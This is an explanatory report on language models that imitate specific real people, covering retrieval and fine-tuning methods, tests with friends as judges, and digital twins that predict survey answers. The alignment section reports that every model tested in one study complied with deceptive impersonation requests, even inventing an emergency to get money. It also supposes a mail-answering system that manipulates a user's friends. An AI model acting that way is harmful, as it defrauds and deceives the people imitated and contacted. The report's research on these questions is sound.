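# Language models that simulate specific people, and what they change for AI alignment

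## What it means for a language model to simulate a particular person

Person simulation is the use of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to produce what a particular real person, the target, would say, answer or decide. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates one of the paper's authors. He had gathered 434,085 messages from six apps, covering conversations with 2,949 people between 2013 and 2024. When a friend starts a chat about, for example, how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, the program searches this archive for the 50 passages closest in meaning to the chat so far, a step called retrieval. It combines them in a prompt with his personality test results, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography, and sends the prompt to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with no special training on him.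 The reply appears at the speed of human typing. The friends in this small study did not know that an AI was taking part, and their guesses about who was the real man did not differ detectably from chance.

Giving such an archive to an AI company's software has since become easy. In August 2026 OpenAI released a feature that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search, read, write and send a user's Apple messages, as Gurman reported in *ChatGPT can now control iMessage, raising potential Apple privacy concerns*. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish a tool that adapts to its user from an agent that replicates the user. A program that sends texts on instruction is a tool and does not itself simulate the user, but it works from the same data as an agent that does.

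Before ChatGPT's release, *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defined a mimetic model as a model of a specific individual that produces new behaviour in response to whoever interacts with it. This responsiveness separates it from a deepfake, which is usually a fixed, fabricated recording. The paper also named four roles: the target who is imitated, the creator who builds the model, the operator who runs it, and the interactor who deals with it. In the elephant chat, the target helped build his own imitation, and only the friend didn't know about it. In a fraudster's version, the target wouldn't know either.

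### From predicting text to predicting a person

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, given the tokens so far. This distribution is written $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. To produce a reply, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as this loop plus a system for taking turns and an opening text that sets the scene and describes the character who will answer. The program in the elephant chat is built the same way, but its opening text describes a real man and includes samples of his words.

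People come into it because the text that a model trains on had authors, and the next word depends on who is writing. After "running late" one person adds an apology and another a laughing emoji. Let $c$ be the text so far and $a$ a possible author. The probability of the next token $x$ then splits into two factors:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\,P(x \mid a, c)$$

The first factor is a guess about who wrote the text so far, and the second is a prediction of how that author would continue it. The equation is true of any text, so it cannot show that a neural network computes the two factors separately, but it does show how inferring the author helps with prediction.

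*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed in a small synthetic experiment that a network trained to predict text can represent what type of author wrote it, and that this representation affects the text it generates. The training data was an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes a different set, and type O believes all of them, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict the text without giving it the author's type. At the fifth token of an article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for type A, it generated type-A statements 89% of the time.

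Andreas also reports a less artificial result from Radford and colleagues in 2017. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, again without star ratings, and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The unit's value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable, and setting it high or low made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

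Both experiments concern types of author, or one attitude of an author. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs and aims behind a text. An individual is much more specific than a type, and most individuals have left little or nothing in the training data. To make up for that, each prompt in the elephant chat includes 25,000 tokens of old messages, which narrow the first factor from "young man, technical job, jokes a lot" towards one man. Individuation is how far a simulation captures what sets the target apart from similar people. The mechanism doesn't guarantee much individuation, and a model that has inferred only the type will still write fluent, plausible messages.

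### Simulator and simulacrum

In 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed two terms for this that are still in use. The simulator is the model that generates text, and a simulacrum is the character it generates at a given moment. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern saints and burglars alike but aren't held responsible for burglaries.

Shanahan and colleagues adopted the distinction and proposed a test of it that anyone can try. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it in twenty questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. The earlier answers had narrowed the range of possible objects without the model ever choosing one. On their account, a conversation narrows the range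 of characters in the same way, and the model does not settle on one well-defined role in advance.

This matters to anyone who wants to use a simulation to learn about the real person. Suppose the friend asks whether he will come to a wedding in May. The model may answer yes in one run and no in another from the same point, both in his usual tone. The real man has an answer, or can at least check his diary, but the simulation has only a range of answers that the archive leaves open, and a single reply doesn't show how wide that range is. The model also bases its predictions on the friend's own messages, so the friend can unintentionally make the character less like the real man.

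Shanahan and colleagues maintain that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and no true voice that a clever prompt could bring out. They were writing about the base model, before companies train it further to be helpful and polite. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, accept the simulator picture for base models but argue that further training on human ratings turns the simulator into an agent with particular goals, which may or may not be the intended ones. According to a later proposal, the persona selection model, this training mostly picks out one character from the many and makes it the default. Nearly every system people use has had this further training, so the comparison with physics is least secure for those systems, even though it would be most reassuring there.

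### Four things that go by the name of imitation

"AI can now imitate people" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

A language model can pass as human without simulating a particular person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, meaning a set of traits and a manner to keep up, judges picked it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real people. The judges weren't comparing it with anyone specific. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) measures likeness to a human separately from likeness to a target person, and counts results like these only towards the first, because an invented persona doesn't copy a real person.

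**Imitating one person's style.** Style includes word choice, punctuation, message length and favourite jokes, but little can be inferred from it about what the person thinks. Judging the imitation requires knowing the person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2026) showed two groups one man's real replies and simulated ones. Strangers often preferred the simulated replies, while people who had known him for at least three years picked out the real ones.

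A digital twin is a person simulation meant to give the answers its target would give in a survey, or make the choices the target would make in an experiment. It does not need to sound like the target. Imitating someone's choices can involve no prose at all, as with the chess engines McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe, which play like a specific human player. Digital twins have so far had modest success at predicting survey answers. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a test by Peng and others in which twins were built from more than 500 of a person's own answers, and their predictions correlated with that person's further responses at only 0.20, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one.

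Existing simulations of a person start from what that person wrote, and many different minds could have written the same messages. This differs from uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, which appears in science fiction and some philosophy. Bereska and Gavves describe the technical version, whole-brain emulation, as a hypothetical process in which a computer runs a detailed three-dimensional model of someone's brain. They think a less ambitious "cognitive emulation" may be feasible, which would use language models as its foundation and reproduce functions such as moral reasoning without the biology. Existing simulations don't do this either, and Bereska and Gavves say it would require advances in reading the internals of networks.

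Fooling a friend in the elephant chat is therefore evidence that the model can imitate the man's style for ten minutes, on a topic the experimenters chose. It is hardly any evidence that the model can predict how the real man would vote on a jury, and no evidence that anything in the computer has his inner life. Proposals to use simulated people as advisers or voters need the third thing. Fraud needs only the second, or only the first when the victims are strangers.

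### Alignment, misuse and general intelligence

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, or what people value. These aims can conflict when a model simulates a person. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested complied with requests to impersonate someone deceptively, even inventing an emergency to get money. A model that does this follows the user's intention but acts against what people value, and against its designers' intention too if they meant it to refuse.

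The harm in that example is misuse, because a person directs the AI to cause it. Misalignment is harm that comes from the AI's own aims or from its training. For example, a system that answers someone's mail would be misaligned if it used its detailed knowledge of his friends to talk them into things nobody had asked for. Restricting access, training models to refuse, and prosecuting offenders can reduce misuse, but they don't address misalignment in a system whose operator means well. Some cases involve both, as when a person uses a clever prompt to exploit a weakness in how a model was trained to refuse, but most are clearly one or the other.

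From here on, general intelligence means the ability to learn and carry out nearly any intellectual task that a person can, including new and long ones. Many arguments about misalignment concern systems with that ability, but language models can simulate specific people at some level of quality before they have it. Shi and colleagues got their best imitations by fine-tuning a model of eight billion parameters, small for its time, on a person's messages. The fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights using a smaller, chosen set of examples, cost under five dollars in computing.

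### When a problem counts as new

Whether person simulation creates an alignment problem of its own depends on what counts as a new problem. The test applied in the following sections is this report's own. A problem is new if it meets three conditions:

1. It would be absent without person simulation.
2. The usual remedies do not cover it.
3. It can arise before general intelligence.

A problem that fails the first condition is an old one, even if person simulation makes it worse. The third condition excludes problems that only a generally intelligent system could cause. Such problems would arrive along with all the other problems of those systems, so there would be little reason to attribute them to person simulation.

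The privacy of the people at the other end of the messages is a convenient test case, though it is less a matter of alignment. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, points out that one person can give ChatGPT years of conversations without permission from anyone else in them. This complaint fails the first condition, because it holds even if the software only searches and summarises, and people showed one another's letters around long before there was software. Person simulation still makes the problem worse, because something said in confidence can now come up in a chat with a third party, in words that nobody wrote. Because of this risk, Wellyanto and colleagues had someone watch every session, ready to stop it if the program revealed something about another person, which never happened.

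A weakness of the first condition is that almost any problem looks new when described narrowly enough. McIlroy-Young and colleagues discuss a chess player who prepares for a match by playing a model of the opponent as often as time allows. The opponent's problem is new if it is described as losing to someone who has rehearsed against a copy of you, but as old as published games if it is described as losing to someone who has studied your games. This report describes problems by the harm and leaves out the means, so it counts the chess case as old. This is a strict rule that favors "old" verdicts. Readers who think an old harm becomes a new problem when it is made sufficiently easier to cause, or more precise, will want to change some of them.

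## Imitating one person in conversation

Builders of conversational imitations nearly always use the target's own messages, and collecting them is mostly routine. The man whom Wellyanto and colleagues simulated copied his Apple messages from a database file on his Mac and used WhatsApp's export function. He requested the rest from Meta, Tinder and Hinge, because privacy law requires such companies to let users download their records. The dating apps left out the other person's messages. He wrote 38.9% of the messages in the finished archive, but a builder needs the others too, because a reply makes little sense without the message it answers.

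He then removed links, pictures, automated notices and sensitive conversations, and replaced every name with a code. Someone also has to decide where one conversation ends and the next begins. Shi and colleagues ended a conversation after six hours of silence. Guo and colleagues merged whatever a person sent within two minutes into one message, and paired a message with a reply only if the reply came within five minutes. They also discarded repetitive replies that carry little information, such as bare acknowledgments. That makes sense for training, but if a man answers half his messages with "ok", this filtering removes part of his manner before training starts.

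What remains can go into a prompt, into the model's weights through fine-tuning, or into both.

### What goes into a 31,000-token prompt

Wellyanto and colleagues' program builds a new prompt of about 31,000 tokens each time someone writes in the chat room. About 25,000 of those tokens are old messages, and 3,300 are the autobiography. The rest are the instructions (about 1,500), notes on the man's writing habits (600), his personality scores (400), and the current chat, with its topic and the time left (130). Each call to the model costs 3.9 cents.

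The instructions tell the model to imitate the person, stay on topic, avoid bullet points and Gemini's usual style, invent no biographical facts and never repeat a message. They present the task only as writing as this man in a group chat, and don't mention a judge, a rival or any deception.

The program picks the old messages by comparing meanings. It cuts the archive into pieces of 500 tokens, and a separate model turns each piece into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The current chat gets an embedding $q$ of its own. The usual measure of how close $q$ is to the embedding $m$ of an old piece is the cosine of the angle between them:

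$$\cos(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are largely unrelated. The 50 closest pieces go into the prompt. At 500 tokens each, they make up the 25,000 tokens.

Closeness in meaning does not indicate whom the man was writing to, which affected his tone. An early prototype that drew only on WhatsApp, where he wrote to his family, was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirtatious. The final version pools messages from all six apps, and Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that later systems should adjust to the relationship between the speakers.

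The smaller parts of the prompt fill gaps in the archive. People seldom tell their friends where they grew up, so the autobiography supplies basic facts. The model treated the man's "ok2", which is Indonesian slang, as a typo until the notes explained it. The personality scores, from a 120-question test, seemed to do little except offset Gemini's default politeness. These are all the builders' impressions. They never ran the system with one part removed, and they concede that a prompt without the archive might have produced much of what they observed.

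### Putting the person into the weights

For fine-tuning, the archive has to become a set of examples. Shi and colleagues paired each stretch of conversation with what the target actually replied. The average example had about 570 tokens of conversation and a reply of only 20. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the real reply $y$ more probable after the conversation $c$, which means lowering this sum over the tokens of the reply:

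$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid c, y_1 \ldots y_{t-1})$$

A prompt gives the model evidence about who is writing. Fine-tuning changes the model so that it expects this writer from the start.

Retraining every weight on a few thousand short texts can damage the model. Guo and colleagues found that it made performance substantially worse, and Shi and colleagues noticed that it made a model jump between topics at random. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction to some of them:

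$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, a small number that the builder chooses, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, the value that Shi and colleagues used, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so training sets only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The correction can change the matrix in only eight independent directions. That seems to be enough to teach a model to write terse replies in lower case while leaving it able to hold a conversation.

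Fine-tuning alone doesn't make the model reliable about facts. In one of the published chats, a judge asks a fine-tuned model about its first expensive purchase. The model comes up with a 4K camera that it later sold, and then a former habit of photographing friends. The judge couldn't recall the imitated person ever being interested in photography, but still rated the model 6 out of 7 for being human.

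Shi and colleagues first tried to supply the facts with ordinary retrieval, but it kept returning disconnected or outdated pieces. They then built a three-layer memory. A language model summarises each conversation into a short record, combines related records into larger ones, and writes general headings over those, such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". During a chat, a second model, the memory manager, checks whether the memories it last fetched are still enough. If they aren't, it reads the headings, opens the records under the relevant ones, and gives the model that writes the reply at most seven memories. The headings keep dates attached to events, so the writing model is less likely to treat a job from 2018 as the target's current one.

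### Three minutes with a friend or a machine

Shi and colleagues tested these methods on 114 judges, each of whom knew at least one of 12 targets. A judge chatted for three minutes with a single partner, either the target or a simulation of the target, and then rated the partner from "definitely AI" to "definitely human". The judges knew what the study was about and learned the truth after every chat. All the simulations in the table used the layered memory unless noted otherwise.

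| Who was typing | Chats | Taken for the real person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5.41% | 2.15 |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 12.50% | 3.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25.00% | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 94 | 25.43% | 4.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4,000 examples | 111 | 35.14% | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 13,000 examples, no memory | 93 | 42.11% | 4.62 |
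| Llama 3.1 8B, about 13,000 examples | 108 | 44.44% | 4.78 |
| The target | 285 | 70.53% | 2.70 |

The real people passed 70.53% of the time, so judges mistook their own acquaintances for machines in about three chats out of ten. The best simulation passed 44.44% of the time, which should be compared with 70.53% rather than 100%.

With 500 examples, a small model matched Claude and clearly beat GPT-4o and o1. Only the models trained on the full archive were clearly ahead of Claude. Shi and colleagues write in their introduction that 500 examples were enough to exceed the best prompted models, but their table doesn't support this. The 500-example model's lead over Claude is 0.43 percentage points, less than half of one chat, and the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. (25.43% of 94 chats isn't a whole number, so either the count or the percentage is slightly off.) Later in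 the paper they write "match or surpass", and "match" is fair.

There is also little evidence that the layered memory helped. It raised the pass rate from 42.11% to 44.44%, well within the error. Judges' ratings of the model rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics such as favourite holidays, and fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on general ones such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. This pattern fits the failure Shi and colleagues describe, in which the model forces a remembered detail into a chat where it doesn't belong, but both changes are small enough to be noise.

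The table also doesn't show that prompting is a poor method in general. The prompted models lost to the fine-tuned ones, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of material. The prompted models had the layered memory for facts, but for style they got only one sample of 15 to 38 messages. The prompt in the elephant chat holds dozens of times as much old text as such a sample, and the fine-tuned models were trained on up to 13,000 of the target's replies.

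The judge had to choose between the person they knew and an AI, so a model that texted like any student in their early twenties might pass often without resembling the target in particular. None of the configurations tested for this by fine-tuning a model on someone else's messages and presenting it under the target's name. That comparison would have shown how much of the 44.44% pass rate came from imitating the target specifically.

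Judges who reliably caught the simulations did so by asking about the present, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where their conversation partner was at that moment. Asking directly whether the partner was an AI didn't work. The halftime show question would probably work less well against a model with web search. Questions about the target's surroundings should remain useful for longer, unless the program also has access to the target's phone.

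### A human impostor for comparison

Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, which adds a human impostor. Three people who know one another enter a chat room under aliases. One is the judge, one plays themselves, and the third impersonates the second. They have ten minutes to plan a rescue or deal with some other emergency, and the rules forbid unrelated personal questions, which would expose the impostor at once. When ten groups of friends played without AI, the judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

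The AI study used 20 friends of the target, who had known him for between 2 and 13 years. In ten rounds, the system took the man's place against a friend impersonating him, and the judge picked the system as the real man in seven. In another twenty rounds, the man played against the system, and the judge picked the man in thirteen. These results suggest that the system imitates him better than his friends do but is less convincing than the man himself. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which would have required nine wins in ten rounds and fifteen in twenty.

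*Identity from the Outside* proposes a score that makes such results easier to compare. A judge's distinguishing advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = |2 \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1|$$

which is 0 for a judge who does no better than a coin and 1 for one who is always right (or always wrong, since a judge who reliably picks the impostor can also tell the two apart). For the man against the system, 13 of 20 gives an advantage of 0.30. For human impostors, 17 of 30 gives 0.13. On these figures the humans were harder to tell from their targets than the machine was from its own, although the players were different people and the margin of error on 13 of 20 stretches from 0 to 0.64.

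Factors other than the quality of the imitation could have affected the results. When the man competed against his imitation, he answered two chats at once, while a separate copy of the system handled each chat. His friends had already spent a round reading the system's messages by then. The order of the rounds also never varied, with the system always taking the man's place first and competing with him later.

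A judge may fail to tell two players apart because the imitation is good or because the judge has too little evidence. The all-human games suggest that too little evidence explains much of the difficulty. Most groups said they relied on the same few cues: word choice, habits such as emoji and typos, and how diligent or outgoing a player seemed. Values and preferences don't come up much when players are planning how to stop a runaway train, and the groups rarely mentioned them as cues.

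The interviews are more informative than the scores about how the system imitated the man's manner. Friends who noticed something wrong mostly complained that the system overdid his style. It used too many emojis, and it opened three messages with the same greeting in the same format, despite the instruction not to repeat itself. It wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, while the real man tends to save it for the end. The retrieved messages show that he uses a phrase, but the model has to infer when he would use it. When one friend called the system incompetent, it didn't react, though the friend thought the real man would have pushed back. Wellyanto and colleagues add that their instruction to stay on topic may have discouraged the model from arguing.

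When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. None of them mentioned timing. The builders had added artificial delays, so the system took about 25 seconds per turn, compared with 26 for the median human.

### Friends, strangers and opinions

All the judges so far knew the target. Guo and colleagues compared acquaintances with strangers, though for only one man. They wrote 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions, and collected his real answers. They used Qwen2.5-7B to simulate him in five ways: retrieval, a memory store, LoRA, and LoRA combined with each of the other two. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked the answers by how likely each was to be his. The strangers had only a basic profile of his education, work and demographic details.

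The acquaintances ranked his real answers first most often, while the strangers significantly preferred the answers from the memory store without LoRA to his own. Guo and colleagues report very small p-values for both results, but their tests treat every ranking as independent, even though all the rankings came from twelve people judging one man. The results are therefore stronger evidence about these judges than about judges in general.

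Acquaintances rated the memory store without LoRA as one of the two worst methods. So the strangers were judging something different, not just judging the same thing less accurately. A friend can judge how much more likely the imitated person is to give an answer than someone similar. A stranger knows only what someone similar would write, and by that standard the full, friendly, well-formed answers that language models are good at writing look better than a real person's offhand ones.

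*Identity from the Outside* conjectures that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse test different things. A general ability to write, plus the target's style and traits, would be enough for a short chat with a stranger. Someone who has known the target longer also tests memory, and someone close to him also knows how he changes in response to what happens to him. That is plausible, but in text, closeness may matter less than how often the judge texts with the target. In the three-minute chats, that frequency and the judge's experience with AI were the only significant predictors of accuracy, apart from which model was used. Friends and siblings who seldom texted the target struggled, and a mother who always phones might do little better than a stranger.

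Guo and colleagues also found a trade-off between style and opinions. LoRA helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and memory helped most with questions about what the man thinks. When asked whether he preferred big or small cities, the man chose big ones, for the people and the exposure. With LoRA alone, the model's reply sounded natural but didn't choose either. It called the question a tough one and asked for the other person's view. With LoRA and the memory store combined, the model answered firmly that small cities were too slow for him, and the judges ranked this reply best of the simulated ones. The combined methods also did better than either part alone across all the questions.

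A likely reason is that a person's style appears in an archive far more often than any one of his opinions. Every message a man sends is an example of his style, so the training data contains thousands of examples. His opinion of small cities may come up twice in ten years, which is too rare to change the weights much, but a search can find it. A handful of retrieved passages, however, isn't enough to override the chatty, balanced manner that the developer trained into the model.

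Retrieval makes a reply more specific, but not necessarily more accurate. Guo and colleagues compare replies to a question about films. LoRA alone gave mysteries and science fiction, retrieval alone gave action and fantasy with *The Lord of the Rings* as an example, and the combination gave science fiction with *Interstellar*. They don't report how the man being imitated answered, so readers can't tell which reply is right.

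Extending the archive back from the latest year improved the best method's results until the archive covered about eight years, after which they levelled off and fell slightly. Guo and colleagues suspect that older messages make the imitation reflect who he used to be as well as who he is now. They scored the replies by counting words shared with his real ones, without using judges, so the results are better evidence about wording than about whether the replies were recognisable as his.

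### What newer models change

The models in these experiments were old by the time the results appeared. Gemini 1.5 Pro is no longer in service, and Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and the versions of Claude, GPT-4o and o1 used in the three-minute chats all date from 2024. No one seems to have tested a 2026 model yet with friends of the person being imitated as judges. The evidence on newer models comes from software that scores text, or from judges who don't know that person.

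*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of people: users of a Chinese microblog, users of the messaging app Telegram, and characters from eight novels. Each model received samples of what a person had written or said before, then either picked the person's real reply to a new message from four options or wrote a reply itself. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the real reply 76.2% of the time on average. When it wrote the replies itself, GPT-5 identified them among three wrong options 47.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggests that recognising a person's reply is easier than writing one.

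Even the 76.2% may overstate the models' ability. Claude scored 90.2% on the novels and 84.4% on Telegram, but only 53.9% on the microblog. The wrong options for the microblog were real replies by other people. A language model wrote the wrong options for the novels. The paper describes those for Telegram as written by GPT-5 in one place and as real messages in another. When the wrong options are machine-written, a model can do well by spotting the one a human wrote, without knowing anything about the person. The microblog score is therefore probably the best guide to individuation. On a sample of 50 microblog items, three human annotators who didn't know the users either averaged 64%, against 60% for GPT-5.

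Du and colleagues also broke the scores down by ability. Models did best on word choice and consistent opinions, and worst on tone and on remembering facts about the person. Given the trade-off, we would expect models that learn about the person only from a prompt to be weak on tone.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent across reviews, showed each model samples of a reviewer's writing and had it write in the same style. A program then measured the distance in style between the imitation and the real reviews. On this scale, two reviews by the same person average 0.20 apart, and two by different people average 0.37. An imitation counted as a success if it was within about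 0.26 of the real reviews.

Most models failed, although consistent writers like these turned out to be the easiest to imitate. The models' texts clustered together, apart from those of the people they were supposed to resemble. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but partly because it copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human authors reuse their own. The friends' complaint about the overused greeting described the same problem in an older model, with shorter text. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested four kinds of prompt, one of which had a model write its own instructions, and reached the conclusion in its title.

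These failures occurred with simple prompting, which Gupta and Ishihara chose because they expect most wrongdoers to use it. They cite work by Alperin and others in which a more strategic attack with open models fooled verification software up to 78% of the time. Software also has much more to measure in product reviews of 700 words than a friend has to judge in a three-minute chat, and a text that fails the software can still satisfy a reader.

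Researchers have barely studied how the length of contact affects imitation. The longest chats with a simulated individual lasted ten minutes. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed as human in Finnish-language games held in May 2026, which lasted 30 to 100 minutes. However, it did not have to imitate a specific person, and only 36 people completed the experiment.

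The newest models hold a lot of information about how particular people write. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. It also identified the reviewers behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that a 2020 machine learning conference had never made public. The ability depends on how much of the person's writing the model has probably seen in training. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

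A model's weights may therefore already contain the information needed to imitate a prolific writer, before anyone collects that person's messages. The Amazon experiment, which used slightly older models and ordinary reviewers, gives some reason to doubt that a model can use this information to write like the person. But a builder could generate many candidate replies and keep the one that a recogniser most confidently attributes to the target. None of the systems described here worked that way, so their results don't show how well it would work.

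## Predicting one person's answers and choices

Researchers can score a digital twin without judges by comparing its answers with the person's, which lets them test thousands of people. But the result depends heavily on which score they choose. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that their twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own when asked again. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a correlation of only 0.20 between twins' answers and those of the people they simulated. Most of this gap comes from how the two scores work, not from twins getting worse.

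### From a questionnaire to a score

To build a twin, a researcher asks someone many questions, holds out some of the answers, and puts the rest into a prompt that tells a language model to answer as this person would. The model then answers the held-out questions. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried about a dozen variations on this method, including a summary in place of the full record, explicit reasoning before each answer, and a little fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 71.9% across the variations.

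The simplest score is raw agreement. If a question has fixed options, this is the share of people whose twin picked the same option. If the answer is a number on a scale, the twin gets partial credit for being close:

$$A = 1 - \frac{|h - t|}{R}$$

Here $h$ is the person's answer, $t$ is the twin's, and $R$ is the distance from one end of the scale to the other. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the agreement is 0.83. The formula is generous, since a twin that always picks the midpoint can't score below 0.5.

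People also change a fair number of their answers when they retake the same survey two weeks later, so a twin can't be expected to predict someone better than that person's own earlier answers do. Normalised accuracy accounts for this by dividing the twin's agreement with the person by the person's agreement with themselves on the retest. A score of 1.0 means that the twin matched the person's answers as well as the person's own retest did.

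Correlation across people instead measures whether the people who gave higher answers than others to a question have twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. Researchers calculate it for each question, then average over many questions to get an overall figure.

### The twin that always says yes

A program can have high normalised accuracy without any information about the individual. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and 90% give the same answer when asked again. A program that says yes for everybody agrees with 80% of them, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. It could truthfully be reported in a headline as 89% as accurate as people are about themselves.

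The program gives everyone the same answer, so its correlation across people is undefined, which Peng and colleagues count as zero. If as many people switch from yes to no as from no to yes, the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.69, so there was still much about individuals to predict.

Dividing by retest consistency corrects the top of the scale and leaves the bottom alone. A better question is how much of the available room a twin has used:

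$$G = \frac{A_{\text{twin}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{retest}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

The baseline $A_{\text{base}}$ is the score of a program with little or no information about the individual. If that program gives the most common answer, the always-yes twin gets a $G$ of 0. The published scores are enough to calculate $G$ in a few cases.

### Two hours of interview

Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans by voice for two hours each. The script, which sociologists had written for a different project, covered people's life stories and subjects such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, and each twin's prompt contained the full transcript of the person it simulated. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the surveys, games and experiments two weeks later.

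The 85% comes from 177 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The twins picked the exact answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Twins built only from age, gender, race and political ideology reached a normalised accuracy of 0.71. Against that baseline, $G$ is (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.48. Two hours of conversation therefore closed about half the gap between a demographic guess and the person's own consistency, which is a good result but gives a different impression from "85% as accurate".

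The content of the interviews mattered more than their wording. Normalised accuracy fell only to 0.83 when Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, and was still 0.79 when they deleted a random 80% of each transcript. The summaries would have removed most of what a chat imitation needs to sound like the person.

In the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, twins built from interviews also clearly beat those built from surveys. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, and that advantage has nearly disappeared. The new abstract gives 83% of retest consistency for twins built from interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both together and 74% for demographics alone. It suggests that more material helps little once the model has enough evidence about a subject. On these figures, the best twins have a $G$ of 0.46.

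The results for choices are weaker than those for opinions. In the economic games, where participants decided how much money to share with a stranger or risk on one, interview twins had a normalised correlation of 0.66, but their average error was no smaller than that of the demographic twins.

Park and colleagues also compared the size of each experiment's effect among people and among twins, and found a correlation of 0.98. But there were only five experiments, and one effect was more than ten times as large as any other. Without it, the correlation is about 0.75. In the three other experiments where people showed a clear effect, the effect among twins was three to nine times as large. Twins built from demographics alone reached a correlation of 0.93 on the same five experiments, so the 0.98 is weak evidence that twins can predict individuals.

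### The same people, new questions

To protect participants, Park and colleagues restrict access to individual answers, which makes their results hard for outsiders to check. Toubia and colleagues therefore built a public dataset. They paid 2,058 Americans to answer over 500 questions in four sessions totalling about 2.4 hours. The questions covered personality, reasoning, money and demographics. They reserved 16 classic experiments on judgement and a shopping exercise with 40 products for testing predictions.

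The digital twins predicted participants' answers with 71.72% accuracy. When participants retook the questions, they matched their own earlier answers 81.72% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a normalised accuracy of about 88%. Random guessing scored 59.17%, a normalised accuracy of about 72%.

On several tasks these twins behaved much like the always-yes twin. Every twin chose the safer of two lotteries, while people were split. About 45% of people, but only 4% of twins, refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a flu with a 10% risk. When asked to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of twins gave the correct figure of 54.

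Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods to the sharing of false news. They registered their plans in advance, and 1,784 people took part. The twins answered the same 164 questions or tasks, which the paper calls outcomes. Peng and colleagues also ran the comparison that the earlier test had lacked, with versions of the prompt that contained less about the person or nothing at all:

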